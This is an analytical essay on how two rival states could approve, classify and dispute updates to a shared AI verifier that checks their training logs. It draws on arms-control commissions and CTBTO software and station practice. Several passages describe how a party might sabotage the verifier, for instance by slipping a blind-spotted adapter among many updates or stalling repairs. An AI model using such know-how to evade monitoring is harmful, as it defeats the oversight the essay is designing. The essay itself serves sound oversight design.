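In July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside Windows, caused one of the largest computer failures on record. CrowdStrike tested new program code extensively and released it in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The update that caused the failure was instead a content update, a small file that tells the existing code what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike gave these files lighter checks, running them through an automatic checker and then sending them to all customers at once, including those that had chosen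 to wait for new code.

On 19 July one of these files required the software to read a 21st input value, but the code supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing value crashed the software. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the automatic checker was also set up for 21 values, and no earlier file had used the last one, so nobody had noticed the mismatch. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, and technicians had to repair them by hand. The company later began releasing content in stages too.

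This was an accident, so it is weak evidence about sabotage. But it shows that an update with only data and no new code can do great damage. The verifier's system prompt and reference databases are data in the same sense, and A and B should classify a change to them by how it could affect the verdicts.

CrowdStrike had a good reason to hurry, because attackers were using new methods against its customers every day. A verifier that stops working is usually less urgent. If each data centre keeps recording its logs in sealed storage, a repaired verifier can read them a week later, so A and B are delayed but don't lose any evidence. The clearest emergency is a leak of secrets by the verifier. Either party should be able to stop the verifier's output immediately, but neither should be able to stop the recording, because a cheating party could then falsely declare a leak to avoid being recorded.

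For the remaining cases, A and B could allow an emergency patch that changes only the failed component, and never the weights, thresholds or test sets. An engineer from each side would read the patch, and it would run on one copy of the verifier before the rest. It would lapse after 14 days unless the parties had approved it in the ordinary way. If they had, the approved version would then reread all the logs from those days.

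### Where U1, U2 and U3 belong

A and B could manage with four classes.

| Class | What belongs in it | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Changes that restore or preserve the agreed function, with effects that both sides can predict and undo | Technical staff of both parties sign, unless a party objects within 14 days |
| Planned | Changes within a range that the parties have already approved, which pass the tests set for it | Approval board approves the range once, then staff confirm each result |
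| Major | Changes with effects that are hard to predict, or that alter what the verifier reports or reveals | Approval board, with both parties voting in favour |
| Treaty | Changes to what the agreement permits or requires | Both governments, by formal amendment |

Urgency has no row in the table because an emergency patch still has to go through one of these classes afterwards.

U1 is routine. It changes some verdicts, but both sides can predict which ones and confirm the prediction on stored logs. It could add false alarms against A because the verifier will now read an hour it used to drop, but any correct reading of that hour carries the same risk. The screening questions should therefore compare a repair with what the verifier was supposed to do, not with what the faulty version did.

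U2 is a major change the first time because A and B have no approved plan for adapters yet. They can delete the adapter if it performs poorly, but it may affect the verdict on any log, including logs unrelated to the new type of training run. If they write a plan while they examine U2, the next adapter could be a planned change. How far they can trust such a plan depends on whether a small set of added weights can hide a large change in behaviour.

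U3 is also a major change. No plan of this kind could cover it, because even if the new model passed the old tests, much of its behaviour would remain unexamined. It does not need a treaty amendment if the verifier still looks for the same violations and releases the same information.

### A lower alarm threshold

Suppose B proposes lowering the probability of a violation at which the verifier reports a log from 50% to 40%. The change edits one number, and the parties could reverse it in a minute. If each side supplies 10,000 honest logs a year and 1% of them score between 40% and 50%, each side will face 100 more false alarms annually. If the honest work in A's data centres is more unusual than in B's, A might face 200 more and B 50 more.

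How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm entitles inspectors to read part of the log, A will have to reveal more secrets than before and cannot take them back, so the change is at least major. If the 50% figure is in the agreement itself, only an amendment can change it.

The test-ban treaty's simplified procedure covers the list of measurements for screening out harmless events. That screening does not settle what an event was, because member states can obtain the raw data and keep the final judgement. The treaty therefore supports a lighter approach only where screening leaves that judgement to the parties. A and B could reasonably treat a threshold as less serious if it only decided which logs their own experts looked at first, and if those experts could already see all the logs.

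Exempting cautious changes from the consent requirement would not solve the problem, because A and B will each call the change they prefer cautious. Lowering the verifier's threshold, for example, protects B against cheating by A but exposes A to more false accusations. The nuclear regulation partly exempts cautious changes by allowing an operator to alter part of an approved method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, but everybody agrees on which direction is safer for a reactor.

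### A repair that exposes one party more

U1 has an uneven effect too, since it uncovers an hour of A's work and none of B's. A could argue that any change in the balance between the parties is substantive and so needs A's explicit consent. If B accepted this, A could veto the repair of any fault that favoured A, and B would have a reason to look for faults that favoured B and keep quiet about them.

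A better rule is to ask what the parties agreed the verifier should do. If the specification requires the verifier to read every hour of every log, A never had a right to the hidden hour, so U1 takes no right away from A. Suppose instead that B submits a patch that makes the parser also read the electricity records of A's data centres, and B calls the absence of those records a fault. The specification does not mention electricity records, so the patch would create a new duty, and the governments would have to negotiate it.

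The rule works only as well as the specification. Sometimes the specification will not cover a case, or A and B will read it differently, and both will have a stake in the answer. They could reduce these disputes by adding worked examples to the specification, including logs with odd features such as a repeated hour, and recording the correct verdict for each before anyone knows which party it will favour.

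### Who decides the class

Under the nuclear regulation, the operator classifies its own change, and the NRC can check the written evaluation later. The FDA similarly expects manufacturers to judge whether a change fits their authorised plan, and a company that deviates from the plan may face seizure of its products or an injunction. Self-classification is tolerable in both systems because a regulator can punish a false classification.

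The test-ban treaty first gives the decision to the Executive Council. If a state objects that a change is not technical, the Conference decides both whether it is technical and whether to adopt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also proposes an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. It favours few decision-makers because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to a change. This is true of agreements with many members, but in a council of two, no majority can overrule an objection.

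The simplest rule for A and B is that the party proposing a change also proposes its class, and the other party can move it to a stricter class but not a lighter one. Neither side can then pass off a major change as routine, but A can delay U1 by calling it major. A and B could require the objecting party to name the screening question the change fails and provide logged evidence of the failure. They could also let a small neutral panel rule on the class within a fixed time. States would probably accept this more readily than a panel with power to approve the change, because a ruling on the class would never force them to install anything.

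If the panel ruled that U1 was major, A could still vote against it in the approval board. The parties should therefore agree on what happens while a repair is pending. Once both have confirmed the fault in the parser, inspectors could check the repeated hour by hand, at A's expense, until U1 takes effect. A could keep objecting, but it could no longer hide anything by delaying the repair.

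## Joint approval boards and what consultative commissions between rivals achieved

A neutral panel can rule that U2, the adapter for the new type of training run, is a major change, but installing it still takes votes from both A and B on the approval board. Before their first dispute, A and B need to settle the board's powers, members, voting rule, deadlines and default outcome, meaning what happens to the verifier if the members can't agree. The default deserves the most attention, because a party that likes it can get it by refusing to agree.

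The closest precedents are the commissions that Washington and Moscow set up to run their nuclear treaties. The most recent, New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, can serve as a starting point.

| | New START's commission | A board for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Resolve compliance questions and change the treaty's detailed procedures | Accept or reject changes to the baseline |
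| Members | A delegation from each side, led by a commissioner | Engineers and officials from each side, in equal numbers |
| Voting | Both commissioners sign | Both parties vote in favour |
| Deadlines | At least two sessions a year, and a requested session within 45 days of the date proposed | A reply within 30 days and a session within 45 |
| Default | Old procedures continue, but some exchanges need a new decision every year | Still to be chosen |

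### What New START's commission agreed

Either side could demand a session of New START's consultative commission and put any question on its agenda, according to *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty. The commission's work was confidential, but its written agreements were not unless the commission decided otherwise, as the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation explained. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for an engineer to admit a weakness in a device, but it also hides stalling, since outsiders see only what both sides signed.

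The commission signed eight numbered agreements between February 2012 and October 2017. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate its equipment for playing back telemetry, the data that a missile broadcasts in flight. Agreement 4, from September 2012, is closer to the verifier's problem because it let one side bring new technology into the other's territory. Inspectors kept their radiation detectors in tamper-proof containers, and they wanted equipment that could seal the containers and show whether anyone had broken a seal. The agreement worked as follows:

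1. Before bringing the equipment for the first time, the inspecting side sent a list of manufacturers and models.
2. The inspected side had 30 days to consent or refuse, and had to explain a refusal.
3. If the inspecting side wanted to switch to another model, it went through the same steps again.

Both countries had to be able to buy the equipment commercially, so the inspected side could presumably buy a unit and take it apart. It could also examine whatever the inspectors brought, and an escort watched them use it. A and B could adopt most of this, including the duty to explain a refusal, which lets the other side respond to the reasons. But Agreement 4 did not require the reasons to be good, and nobody could overrule a refusal.

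Agreement 7, from April 2017, revised the list of American radiation detectors that inspectors used to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear really was. The new entries allowed two neutron detectors and two electronic counters. If a check showed that a detector could measure any radiation other than neutrons, the parties had to treat it as inoperable and it had to leave the country. Each side could put its own seals on the carrying cases, and representatives of both had to be present when anyone removed a seal. The inspecting side could do the routine maintenance described in the manual while the other side watched, but it had to take a detector out of the country to repair it.

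The rule against extra abilities matters for U2. B wants the adapter to recognise a new type of training run, and A may reasonably fear that the adapter can also extract details of how A trains its models. An inspector can test a neutron detector for an extra ability by holding a gamma-ray source next to it and seeing whether it counts the gamma rays. But nobody has a complete list of the abilities to test for in an adapter, so A and B would have to rely more on limiting what the verifier can output.

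The commission settled some disputes by agreeing on a measurement. A cover hid part of the front of the American Trident II missile during inspections, and Russian inspectors needed to know that the crew had fitted it the way the United States had demonstrated earlier. Agreement 5 required the Americans to take two measurements of the cover's position while the inspectors watched. The average had to be within three centimetres of 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other. Other problems needed no change to the text. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013), the two sides recorded that an identifier the rules required "directly on" a submarine's launch tube could instead go on a sign beside the hatch.

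The Bilateral Consultative Commission also kept working during a serious crisis. On 28 February 2014, while Russian forces were seizing Crimea, it signed both Agreement 5 and that year's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*. Under the decision, each side would share telemetry from one missile launch. Every decision from 2012 to 2019 set the same number, although the treaty allowed up to five.

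This is good evidence that hostile governments can agree on small changes to verification equipment, but much weaker evidence about an AI verifier. Each side owned the detectors it brought, whereas A and B would share one machine, and a neutron detector has a narrow function that both sides can test. The commission also made decisions much more slowly than the board would have to. At 30 changes a year, the verifier would need as many decisions in a little over three months as the commission recorded in its eight agreements, so the board can work only if most changes do not need its approval.

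### Earlier rules against stalling

New START's negotiators copied much of their treaty's commission from that of START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms. START's negotiators had learned from the Special Verification Commission of the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that banned the two countries' intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

In the INF commission, the Soviets had resisted holding a session on a single issue, the costs of carrying out the agreement. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a text by American officials, explains that START's rules therefore allowed a session with only one question on the agenda. A side that received a request for a session had to reply within 14 days and attend. For urgent compliance questions, the reply was due within seven days, and the session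 had to open within ten days of the proposed date. The session also had to end within 30 days, so that neither side could stall by prolonging the talks.

A and B should adopt these rules, but a time limit can end a session without ensuring agreement. If the board has not agreed by the thirtieth day, the default applies, so a party that prefers the default can get it by waiting, even while attending every meeting and replying on time.

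START's commission also tried tacit consent. After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty had five parties: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Agreements* includes an October 1992 rule for agreements that only some of the five had signed. The others had 30 days to accept or object, and a state that did neither was bound. A state that objected had to give the substance of its objection and, unless the parties resolved it first, attend the next session. Any signatory could exempt an agreement from the rule by giving its reasons.

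In one of the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, the five parties added on the same day that a state bound by its silence did not, at that time, have to carry out the agreement's practical activities. The silence rule let the most active parties proceed without waiting for signatures from states with little to do. It is a poor precedent for treating A's failure to answer as consent to install an adapter that will read A's logs.

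The joint statements also show that a cooperative review could take six months. On 15 October 1992 the United States provided the technical specifications of the equipment it would use to monitor a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and the commission recorded Russia's agreement on 14 April 1993. The treaty had not yet entered into force, so there was little urgency, but neither side had an obvious reason to delay.

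### The Russian aircraft that one state refused

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Every participating state has to agree to certify each new aircraft and its cameras. In September 2018, experts from 23 states examined Russia's Tu-214ON, which carried a digital camera. Only the United States refused to sign the certification on 11 September, and it gave no reason, according to *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018). It told the other members on 19 September that it would certify the aircraft, and formally did so on 24 September.

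A technical objection concerns a property of the item under review, so tests or repairs can resolve it. A political objection depends on something else, such as an unrelated dispute, and would remain even if the item were perfect. Washington's objection to the camera would have been technical if it had believed that the camera could photograph in more detail than the treaty allowed, but political if it wanted to put pressure on Russia over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania where Moscow was restricting observation flights.

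There is evidence for both readings. The treaty's members had approved the same camera for two other Russian aircraft in 2016, and the other 22 states raised no objection. Reif reports no change to the aircraft between the refusal and the reversal. In Defense News (2018), Russian officials said the American delegate had cited direct instructions from Washington, and Senator Tom Cotton tied the refusal to Kaliningrad. But Cotton did not make the decision, and Andrea Thompson, the State Department official responsible, told the Senate that her government had needed to consult more technical experts. Pentagon officials had also worried since 2016 that Russia's digital sensors would collect more than American ones, and a camera approved for one aircraft may need new checks in another.

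A board therefore cannot reliably discover why a party objects, and motives are often mixed. If A says that U2 misclassifies A's climate simulations as training runs, the claim may be true and also serve A's interests.

The board can judge the objection itself by asking which part of the specification the change violates, whether others can reproduce the failure, and what test result would make the objector vote yes. It can also ask whether the objector accepted the same feature before, as the United States had with the camera. A party with a sincere technical concern should be able to answer these questions, perhaps after a few weeks of work. If the objector cannot name any result that would satisfy it, it has effectively admitted that its objection is political.

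The holdout state may have reversed quickly in 2018 partly because it stood alone against 22 others. In a board of two, each side can claim that the other is unreasonable. The approval also did not put the aircraft to use. A wider dispute had prevented any treaty flights that year, and Reif reported that none were planned. The United States left the treaty in 2020.

### When one side stopped coming

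New START's commission last met in October 2021, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). The two countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, complaining that resuming inspections would give the United States a one-sided advantage.

The commission was due to discuss this in Cairo from 29 November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov gave technical reasons, including claims that the United States had not fully carried out the treaty, and political ones, including the war in Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms control, he also said that "the decision was made at the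 political level". The treaty's 45-day deadline then passed without a meeting.

In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending New START. The United States proposed an emergency session in March, and Russia promptly refused, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The report attributes the lack of sessions in the following years to Russia alone, while Russian officials blamed U.S. policy toward Ukraine. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and notifications, so each side learned less about the other.

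The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, more than four years after the commission's last session. Most of the commission's agreements were written to last only as long as the treaty, so the rules on seals and detectors ended too. Lewis and Stein mentioned in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After those six months, Kommersant recalled in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits and Washington had declined.

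Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations to replace New START.

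Russia was obliged to attend and didn't, so the commission's procedures did not cause this breakdown, and better ones would probably not have prevented it. A and B's board could do no more if A stopped attending meetings and supplying logs, because even a perfectly updated verifier can't detect anything without logs to read.

The consequences could also be worse for A and B. Without inspections or data exchanges, the United States still judged with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024, though it could not rule out a small excess. Satellite images show missile silos and submarines. They also show data centres, but reveal little about what the chips inside are computing.

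A and B can at least prevent a missed meeting from disabling the verifier. Existing approvals should remain valid while the board is not meeting, and sealed logging should continue.

### U2 under three default rules

Suppose A's engineers have adopted the new type of training run and B's have not. A starts two such runs a month, and the current verifier recognises none of them. B submits U2 on 1 March. A gains from every month of delay and will keep delaying as long as the hidden runs benefit it more than the delay harms it.

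| Default | If A doesn't reply | If A votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | The verifier goes on missing A's new runs | The same |
| Let the old version lapse | The verifier stops when its approval runs out | The same |
| Adopt unless someone objects | U2 takes effect after 30 days | The board needs a second default |

If the default is to **keep the old version**, the verifier has missed 12 of A's runs by 1 September. This has not hurt A, because the verifier still checks B as well as before. The advantage of this default is that nobody can force a sabotaged adapter on anyone. If U2 does contain a deliberate blind spot, A's refusal protects both the verifier and A.

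**The old version's approval could lapse** on a set date, say 1 September, unless the board renews it or approves a successor. This is meant to make both parties compromise, because both would lose the verifier. But as with signatures that expire, a party that wants less verification can wait, and a lapse would hide A's ordinary runs as well as its new ones.

New START's exchange of telemetry had such a default. The two sides had to agree to it anew every year, and they did so routinely from 2012 to 2019. In 2024, Russia's refusal to take part was enough to prevent a decision, so no exchange took place.

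A and B could agree that both sides must pause large training runs whenever no approved verifier is working, so that A would lose by stalling. But B could use the rule to stop an important run in A's data centres by blocking a harmless update shortly before the deadline. The party with less to lose from a pause would have the stronger position in every dispute, whatever the merits of the update.

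The rule for routine repairs like U1 is to adopt them unless someone objects. This is too risky for U2, which would take effect on 31 March if A said nothing. B could submit a sabotaged adapter among 20 other updates and hope that A's reviewers ran out of time. START's signatories could exempt an agreement from the rule that silence meant consent, and A and B should exempt all major changes.

This default also covers only silence. If A objects, the board still needs to know whether to keep the old version or let it lapse.

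For major changes, keeping the old version seems the least dangerous choice if the parties take away most of what A gains by waiting. The simplest way to do this is to reread the sealed logs after each update. If the board approves U2 on 1 September, the updated verifier finds the 12 runs missed since 1 March. Rereading deters A only if A expects the board to approve U2 eventually. It also comes too late to prevent a violation, since A may have finished training a forbidden model in April.

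A stronger measure is to run U2 beside the old version while the dispute continues. The old version still gives the verdicts, and anything that only U2 flags goes to human inspectors as a lead. A sabotaged U2 could waste the inspectors' time, but it couldn't suppress an alarm from the old version. It might still leak secrets, so its output would have to be as restricted as the old version's, perhaps to a log number and a yes or no.

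A would have to accept this arrangement when it joined the agreement, because code it had not approved would read its logs. It might well refuse, in which case inspectors could check a sample of the disputed logs by hand, as they would for the hour that U1 restores.

### Unanimity or a neutral secretariat

With two parties, the case for unanimity is strong, because if the board needed only one vote to change the verifier, either party could plant a blind spot. The parties accept the machine's verdicts because each approved the machine. If B installed U2 over A's objection and U2 then flagged A for cheating, A would dismiss the finding, and other governments might believe A. A veto also makes joining the agreement safer, since neither party has to predict every update the other might propose.

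However, a veto lets the party that benefits from a fault preserve it. Neutral experts with the power to approve updates could end a deadlock, and the permanent technical staff of a multilateral body such as the nuclear-test-ban organisation might serve as a model. But rivals have rarely given outsiders much power over verification between themselves. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) counts who carries out verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015, using data coded for 99 verification mechanisms. Uppsala University published the results, which came from a research sprint.

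In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements with more than two parties, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty carried out the inspections in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%.

Institutions ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, the most confrontational kind, in which one state asks for a check because it suspects another. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when relations are adversarial. For AI, they recommend starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, while preparing for an international inspectorate.

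The figures support a modest role for a secretariat, but they aren't conclusive. They cover who inspects, but not who approves changes to the inspectors' equipment. They also show what states agreed to, which may differ from what worked. There are few challenge verifications, and they are concentrated in multilateral agreements, where a standing body is more common anyway. An agreement between A and B would be bilateral, and almost no bilateral agreements used a standing body.

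A secretariat would be easier to accept if it could establish facts but not cast a vote. Its staff would keep the calendar, rerun disputed tests and publish the results to both parties. With U2, the process could go like this:

1. On 1 March B submits the adapter, its training data and its test results to A and the secretariat.
2. By 31 March A either accepts the change or objects. An objection has to include the failure A has found, the logs that show it, and the result that would change A's vote.
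3. The board meets by 15 April. The secretariat tries to reproduce the failure on logs that both sides have sealed.
4. The session closes by 15 May, and both parties vote.

Suppose A claims that U2 raises false alarms on 8% of its climate simulations, but the secretariat finds 0.2%. A can still vote no and keep the old version in place, but it must then pay for the arrangement for pending changes, in which U2 runs beside the old version or inspectors check by hand. If the secretariat had found 8%, A would pay nothing and B would have to repair the adapter.

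The staff would need access to the weights and to confidential logs, which would make them obvious targets for bribery and spying. They would also have to be able to test a modern AI model and come from countries that neither party could pressure, and there may not be many such people. A and B could each appoint a third of the staff, jointly choose the rest, and have a mixed team run every test. If A and B couldn't agree on the joint appointments, each could run the disputed tests on the same sealed logs and compare results. They would then have no neutral opinion, but two honest laboratories should get the same answer on a claim as simple as 8% against 0.2%.

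## How the nuclear-test-ban organisation certifies stations and changes its software

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already has a permanent international staff in Vienna that maintains and updates verification equipment for rival states. The organization has built most of its monitoring network even though the treaty is not in force. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 stations had been certified by the end of 2025. Of the 321 stations, 170 are for ground vibrations, 60 for very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 for sound in the sea and 80 for radioactive material (Pérez Campos, *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, 2025). The stations send their data to the International Data Centre, where programs detect and locate events and analysts correct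 the results. Member states receive the raw data and the finished lists of events.

### Certifying a station

The United States, Russia and China all host stations, so each is home to some of the equipment that monitors it. Before accepting a station, CTBTO's technical staff, the secretariat, checks that it meets a common specification. Engineers at Sandia, an American national laboratory, prepared American stations for this check. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, describe how it worked around 2000:

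1. The station's operator collects site maps, wiring diagrams, sensor specifications and the calibration of every spare sensor.
2. Engineers test the components. They place a seismometer next to a calibrated one and compare the recordings, for example.
3. The station runs for a trial period, at least three months for some types, while engineers look for gaps and errors in the data. Changing the configuration during the trial may delay certification.
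4. A Certification Team from the secretariat visits and requests tests. Sandia rehearsed this visit by checking, among other things, how the station recovered from a power cut and whether it signed its data correctly.
5. The team lists any problems, separating those the operator must fix first from recommendations. Once satisfied, it asks the secretariat's Certification Group to approve the station.

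A and B could copy the last step, in which the people who examined the station do not give the final approval.

### When a changed station needs a new check

Equipment wears out, and its replacement may behave differently. CTBTO defines revalidation as a review of a station's certification after a change that significantly affects its system response, its detection capability, or the availability or quality of its data. The system response is the relation between ground movement and the numbers the station records.

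Suppose an engineer installs a seismometer that is 10% more sensitive, but the data centre continues to use the old response. Every ground movement will look 10% too large. Magnitude depends on the base-10 logarithm of the movement, so this station's magnitudes will be too high by

log₁₀(1.1) ≈ 0.04.

This error is small but outside the permitted range. The specifications require calibration results to be within 5% of the nominal response in amplitude and within 5 degrees of it in phase (the position of a wave within its cycle), according to *Seasonal variations of the magnitude residuals* (Pretorius, Guenther and Starovoyt, 2025).

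Molero Alonso, Starovoyt and colleagues (2023), in *Revalidation Process for International Monitoring System Waveform Technologies Stations*, explain who decides. The secretariat's engineering section submits the case to a Configuration Management Board, which rules on whether the station needs revalidation. After the upgrade, the engineers write a report and the Certification Group reviews it. The report has to include:

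- an updated table of technical specifications and a description of the tests;
- a study of background noise with different equipment settings;
- the station's calibration;
- tests of the status flags that the station sends with its data;
- evidence that the station follows the rules for transmitting and protecting data;
- updated documents and database entries.

The engineers who want the upgrade therefore don't decide how much checking it needs. But "significantly" leaves much to judgement, and CTBTO does not appear to have published the board's criteria or membership. In 2023 it sought an outside consultant to review the rules, which it had just merged from two documents into one. It had also begun to move approvals online. The tender, CTBTO's *Review of Configuration Management Plan, Process, and Related Documents* (2023), lists the board's composition and the workflow for change requests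 among the subjects to review, but the plan is not attached.

The host country can also have its own board. An American configuration board had to approve any change to the 37 American stations before Sandia sent the request to Vienna (Rembold, *Station Configuration Management*, 2011). A host could therefore delay an upgrade that would make its station more sensitive, as A or B could on the approval board.

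CTBTO sent a questionnaire to all station operators and received replies for 197 of the 301 installed stations, according to *Station Operators Perspective as Input*. Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco reported in 2025, in *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, that most stations had never been revalidated or had been revalidated only once. The main reasons were deterioration caused by changes in the station's surroundings and the replacement of equipment at the end of its life. Most systems had been running for more than 16 years.

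The pace has to increase as this equipment ages. In 2025 CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects that require revalidation and finished 13 of them. It revalidated ten stations and one separate system for detecting radioactive gases. At ten stations a year, revalidating all 293 certified stations once would take about 29 years. By comparison, A and B expect about 30 changes a year to a single verifier.

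A seismometer is also much easier to recheck than an AI model. Within its working range, its response to a complicated vibration is the sum of its responses to simple ones, so engineers can test it at several frequencies and predict how it will respond to other vibrations. Nobody can predict a verifier's verdict on a new log by adding up its verdicts on old ones. A and B can copy the practice of comparing a changed system with a recorded standard, but they will learn much less from a pass than the seismometer's engineers do.

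### How the data centre changes its software

The data centre received its first processing software in the late 1990s, and its engineers then replaced major parts one at a time. By 2015 the system was fragmented, with duplicated code and outdated technology, according to Harris (2015) in *IDC Reengineering Phase 2 Project Scope*. CTBTO planned to modernise individual programs from 2011, design a common structure from 2014 and begin building the new system in 2017, but building began in 2019. In *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*, Arnal, Zachar and colleagues date the start of the programme to about 2015. They expected in 2025 that development would continue until 2028.

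One goal is to make the analysis reproducible. The new system should record how each result came about and keep a history of its configuration, so that staff can tell which version produced an old result.

Member states supply much of the new software. The data centre is adapting the Geophysical Monitoring System, an open-source American system developed at Sandia. In a trial that ended in July 2025, specialists from 25 national data centres used its new analyst interface and sent comments. The Norwegian institute NORSAR donated a new version of threshold monitoring, which estimates how small an event the network could detect at a given place and time. CTBTO's staff received a prototype in December 2021 and put the tool into internal use in January 2025.

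LocOO3D, another open-source program from Sandia, is more sensitive because it calculates where an event happened. CTBTO began planning to validate it in May 2025. If it passes, a program written in an American weapons laboratory will help locate suspicious events in Russia and China. Russian and Chinese experts can read the code and run it on the stations' raw data, although they would still need to know that CTBTO was running the same program. A monitored state can therefore contribute to shared verification software if the others can check what it contributes.

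Member states supervise the technical work through Working Group B, a committee of their experts and officials. According to a 1997 CTBTO document, the group makes recommendations, and the Preparatory Commission, the body of all signatory states, decides on them where necessary. The subjects of a recent session included the maintenance, development and operation of the station network (NORSAR, 2025).

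The rules for approving ordinary software releases are harder to find. CTBTO's *Software Development and Maintenance of NET-VISA* (2023), a tender for work on that program, outlines them. New software moves progressively from a test environment to an operational one, and staff track problems in a ticketing system. With every delivery, the contractor must describe the changes and list the files each change affected. The contractor receives the coding and documentation standards only on request after signing the contract. The services must come from states that have signed the treaty.

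CTBTO does not appear to have published the full rules, including which changes its staff can approve without Working Group B. Some older rules weren't openly available either. The UN library lists CTBTO's *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999) as a four-page document with limited distribution. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the data centre would catch a harmful update. A and B could also keep their rules from the public, but each would need to see all of them.

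A separate plan will set the tests that the whole data centre must pass before the treaty enters into force. Member states' experts were still working on it in April 2026, when CTBTO's *Technical Meeting on the IDC Validation and Acceptance Test Plan* (2026) discussed revision 6.0.

### What NET-VISA does

NET-VISA is the closest known precedent for U2 or U3, because rival states have accepted this machine-learning program into a shared verification system. The data centre had already used machine learning for a less important job. *Machine learning prospects for automatic SHI processing*, by Saragiotis, Le Bras and colleagues, reports that the early system used small neural networks to identify types of seismic wave.

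When the ground shakes, many stations detect waves at different times, and some detect unrelated noise. A program has to work out which detections came from the same event, a step called association. The older program for this is Global Association. NET-VISA instead looks for the most probable set of events, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(detections | events) × P(events).

The first term on the right is the probability that these events would have produced these detections, given how waves travel and how reliable each station is. The second, the prior, is the probability of the events before the detections are considered. NET-VISA learns both from analyst-corrected lists of past events.

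The prior can determine whether the program reports an event. Suppose some detections are 200 times as likely if an event happened as if they were a coincidence. In an earthquake zone, where the prior odds of an event might be 1 to 10, the detections raise the odds to 20 to 1, and the program reports an event. The same detections in a quiet region with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 raise the odds only to 1 to 50, so the program reports nothing. Yet events in regions with few earthquakes may be the most suspicious.

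*The Effects of Uniform Prior and Event Definition Criteria* (Arora, Arora and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the program that treated all locations as equally likely. This version found more events, including more of those on the analysts' lists, but produced a very large number of false ones. The learned prior therefore saves the analysts a lot of work but makes the program miss some real events.

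### From research idea to approval, 2009 to 2025

*The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2019) dates the first work on NET-VISA to a week-long seismology "boot camp" in March 2009. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented the idea to Working Group B in early 2010. Developers built and tested a version for seismic data in 2012 and 2013, and later added data from the sea and air. Analysts tried it in 2013 and 2014 with good results.

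From 2015 to 2017, CTBTO tested NET-VISA offline on all the data from 2013. The developers compared its results with a reference list of 292 events whose locations were known from other evidence. They counted an event as found if the program's estimate was within two minutes of the listed time and five degrees of the listed latitude and longitude.

| List | Reference events found | Average location error | Average error on 93 shared events |
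|---|---|---|---|
| Older program | 99 (34%) | 81 km | 75 km |
| NET-VISA | 135 (46%) | 98 km | 90 km |
| Analysts | 126 (43%) | 21 km | 19 km |

NET-VISA found 36 more events than the older program, and also more than the analysts, who had started from the older program's list. Its locations were less accurate, even on the 93 events that the lists had in common, so this was not only because the extra events were harder to locate. The matching rule was generous, since five degrees of latitude is about 550 km. None of the three lists contained the other 144 events. The comparison also leaves out false alarms.

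Accurate locations matter because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 km. With NET-VISA's average error, inspectors would often go to the wrong place, but the analysts' corrections remove most of that error.

Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (2017), in *NET-VISA, a Bayesian method next-generation automatic association software*, reported that NET-VISA matched 10% more of the events on the analysts' lists and so cut the share of missed events by 40%. These figures would fit a rise in the share of events found from 75% to 85%, with the share missed falling from 25% to 15%. Le Bras and colleagues still argued for a careful introduction, because member states and seismologists around the world use CTBTO's products.

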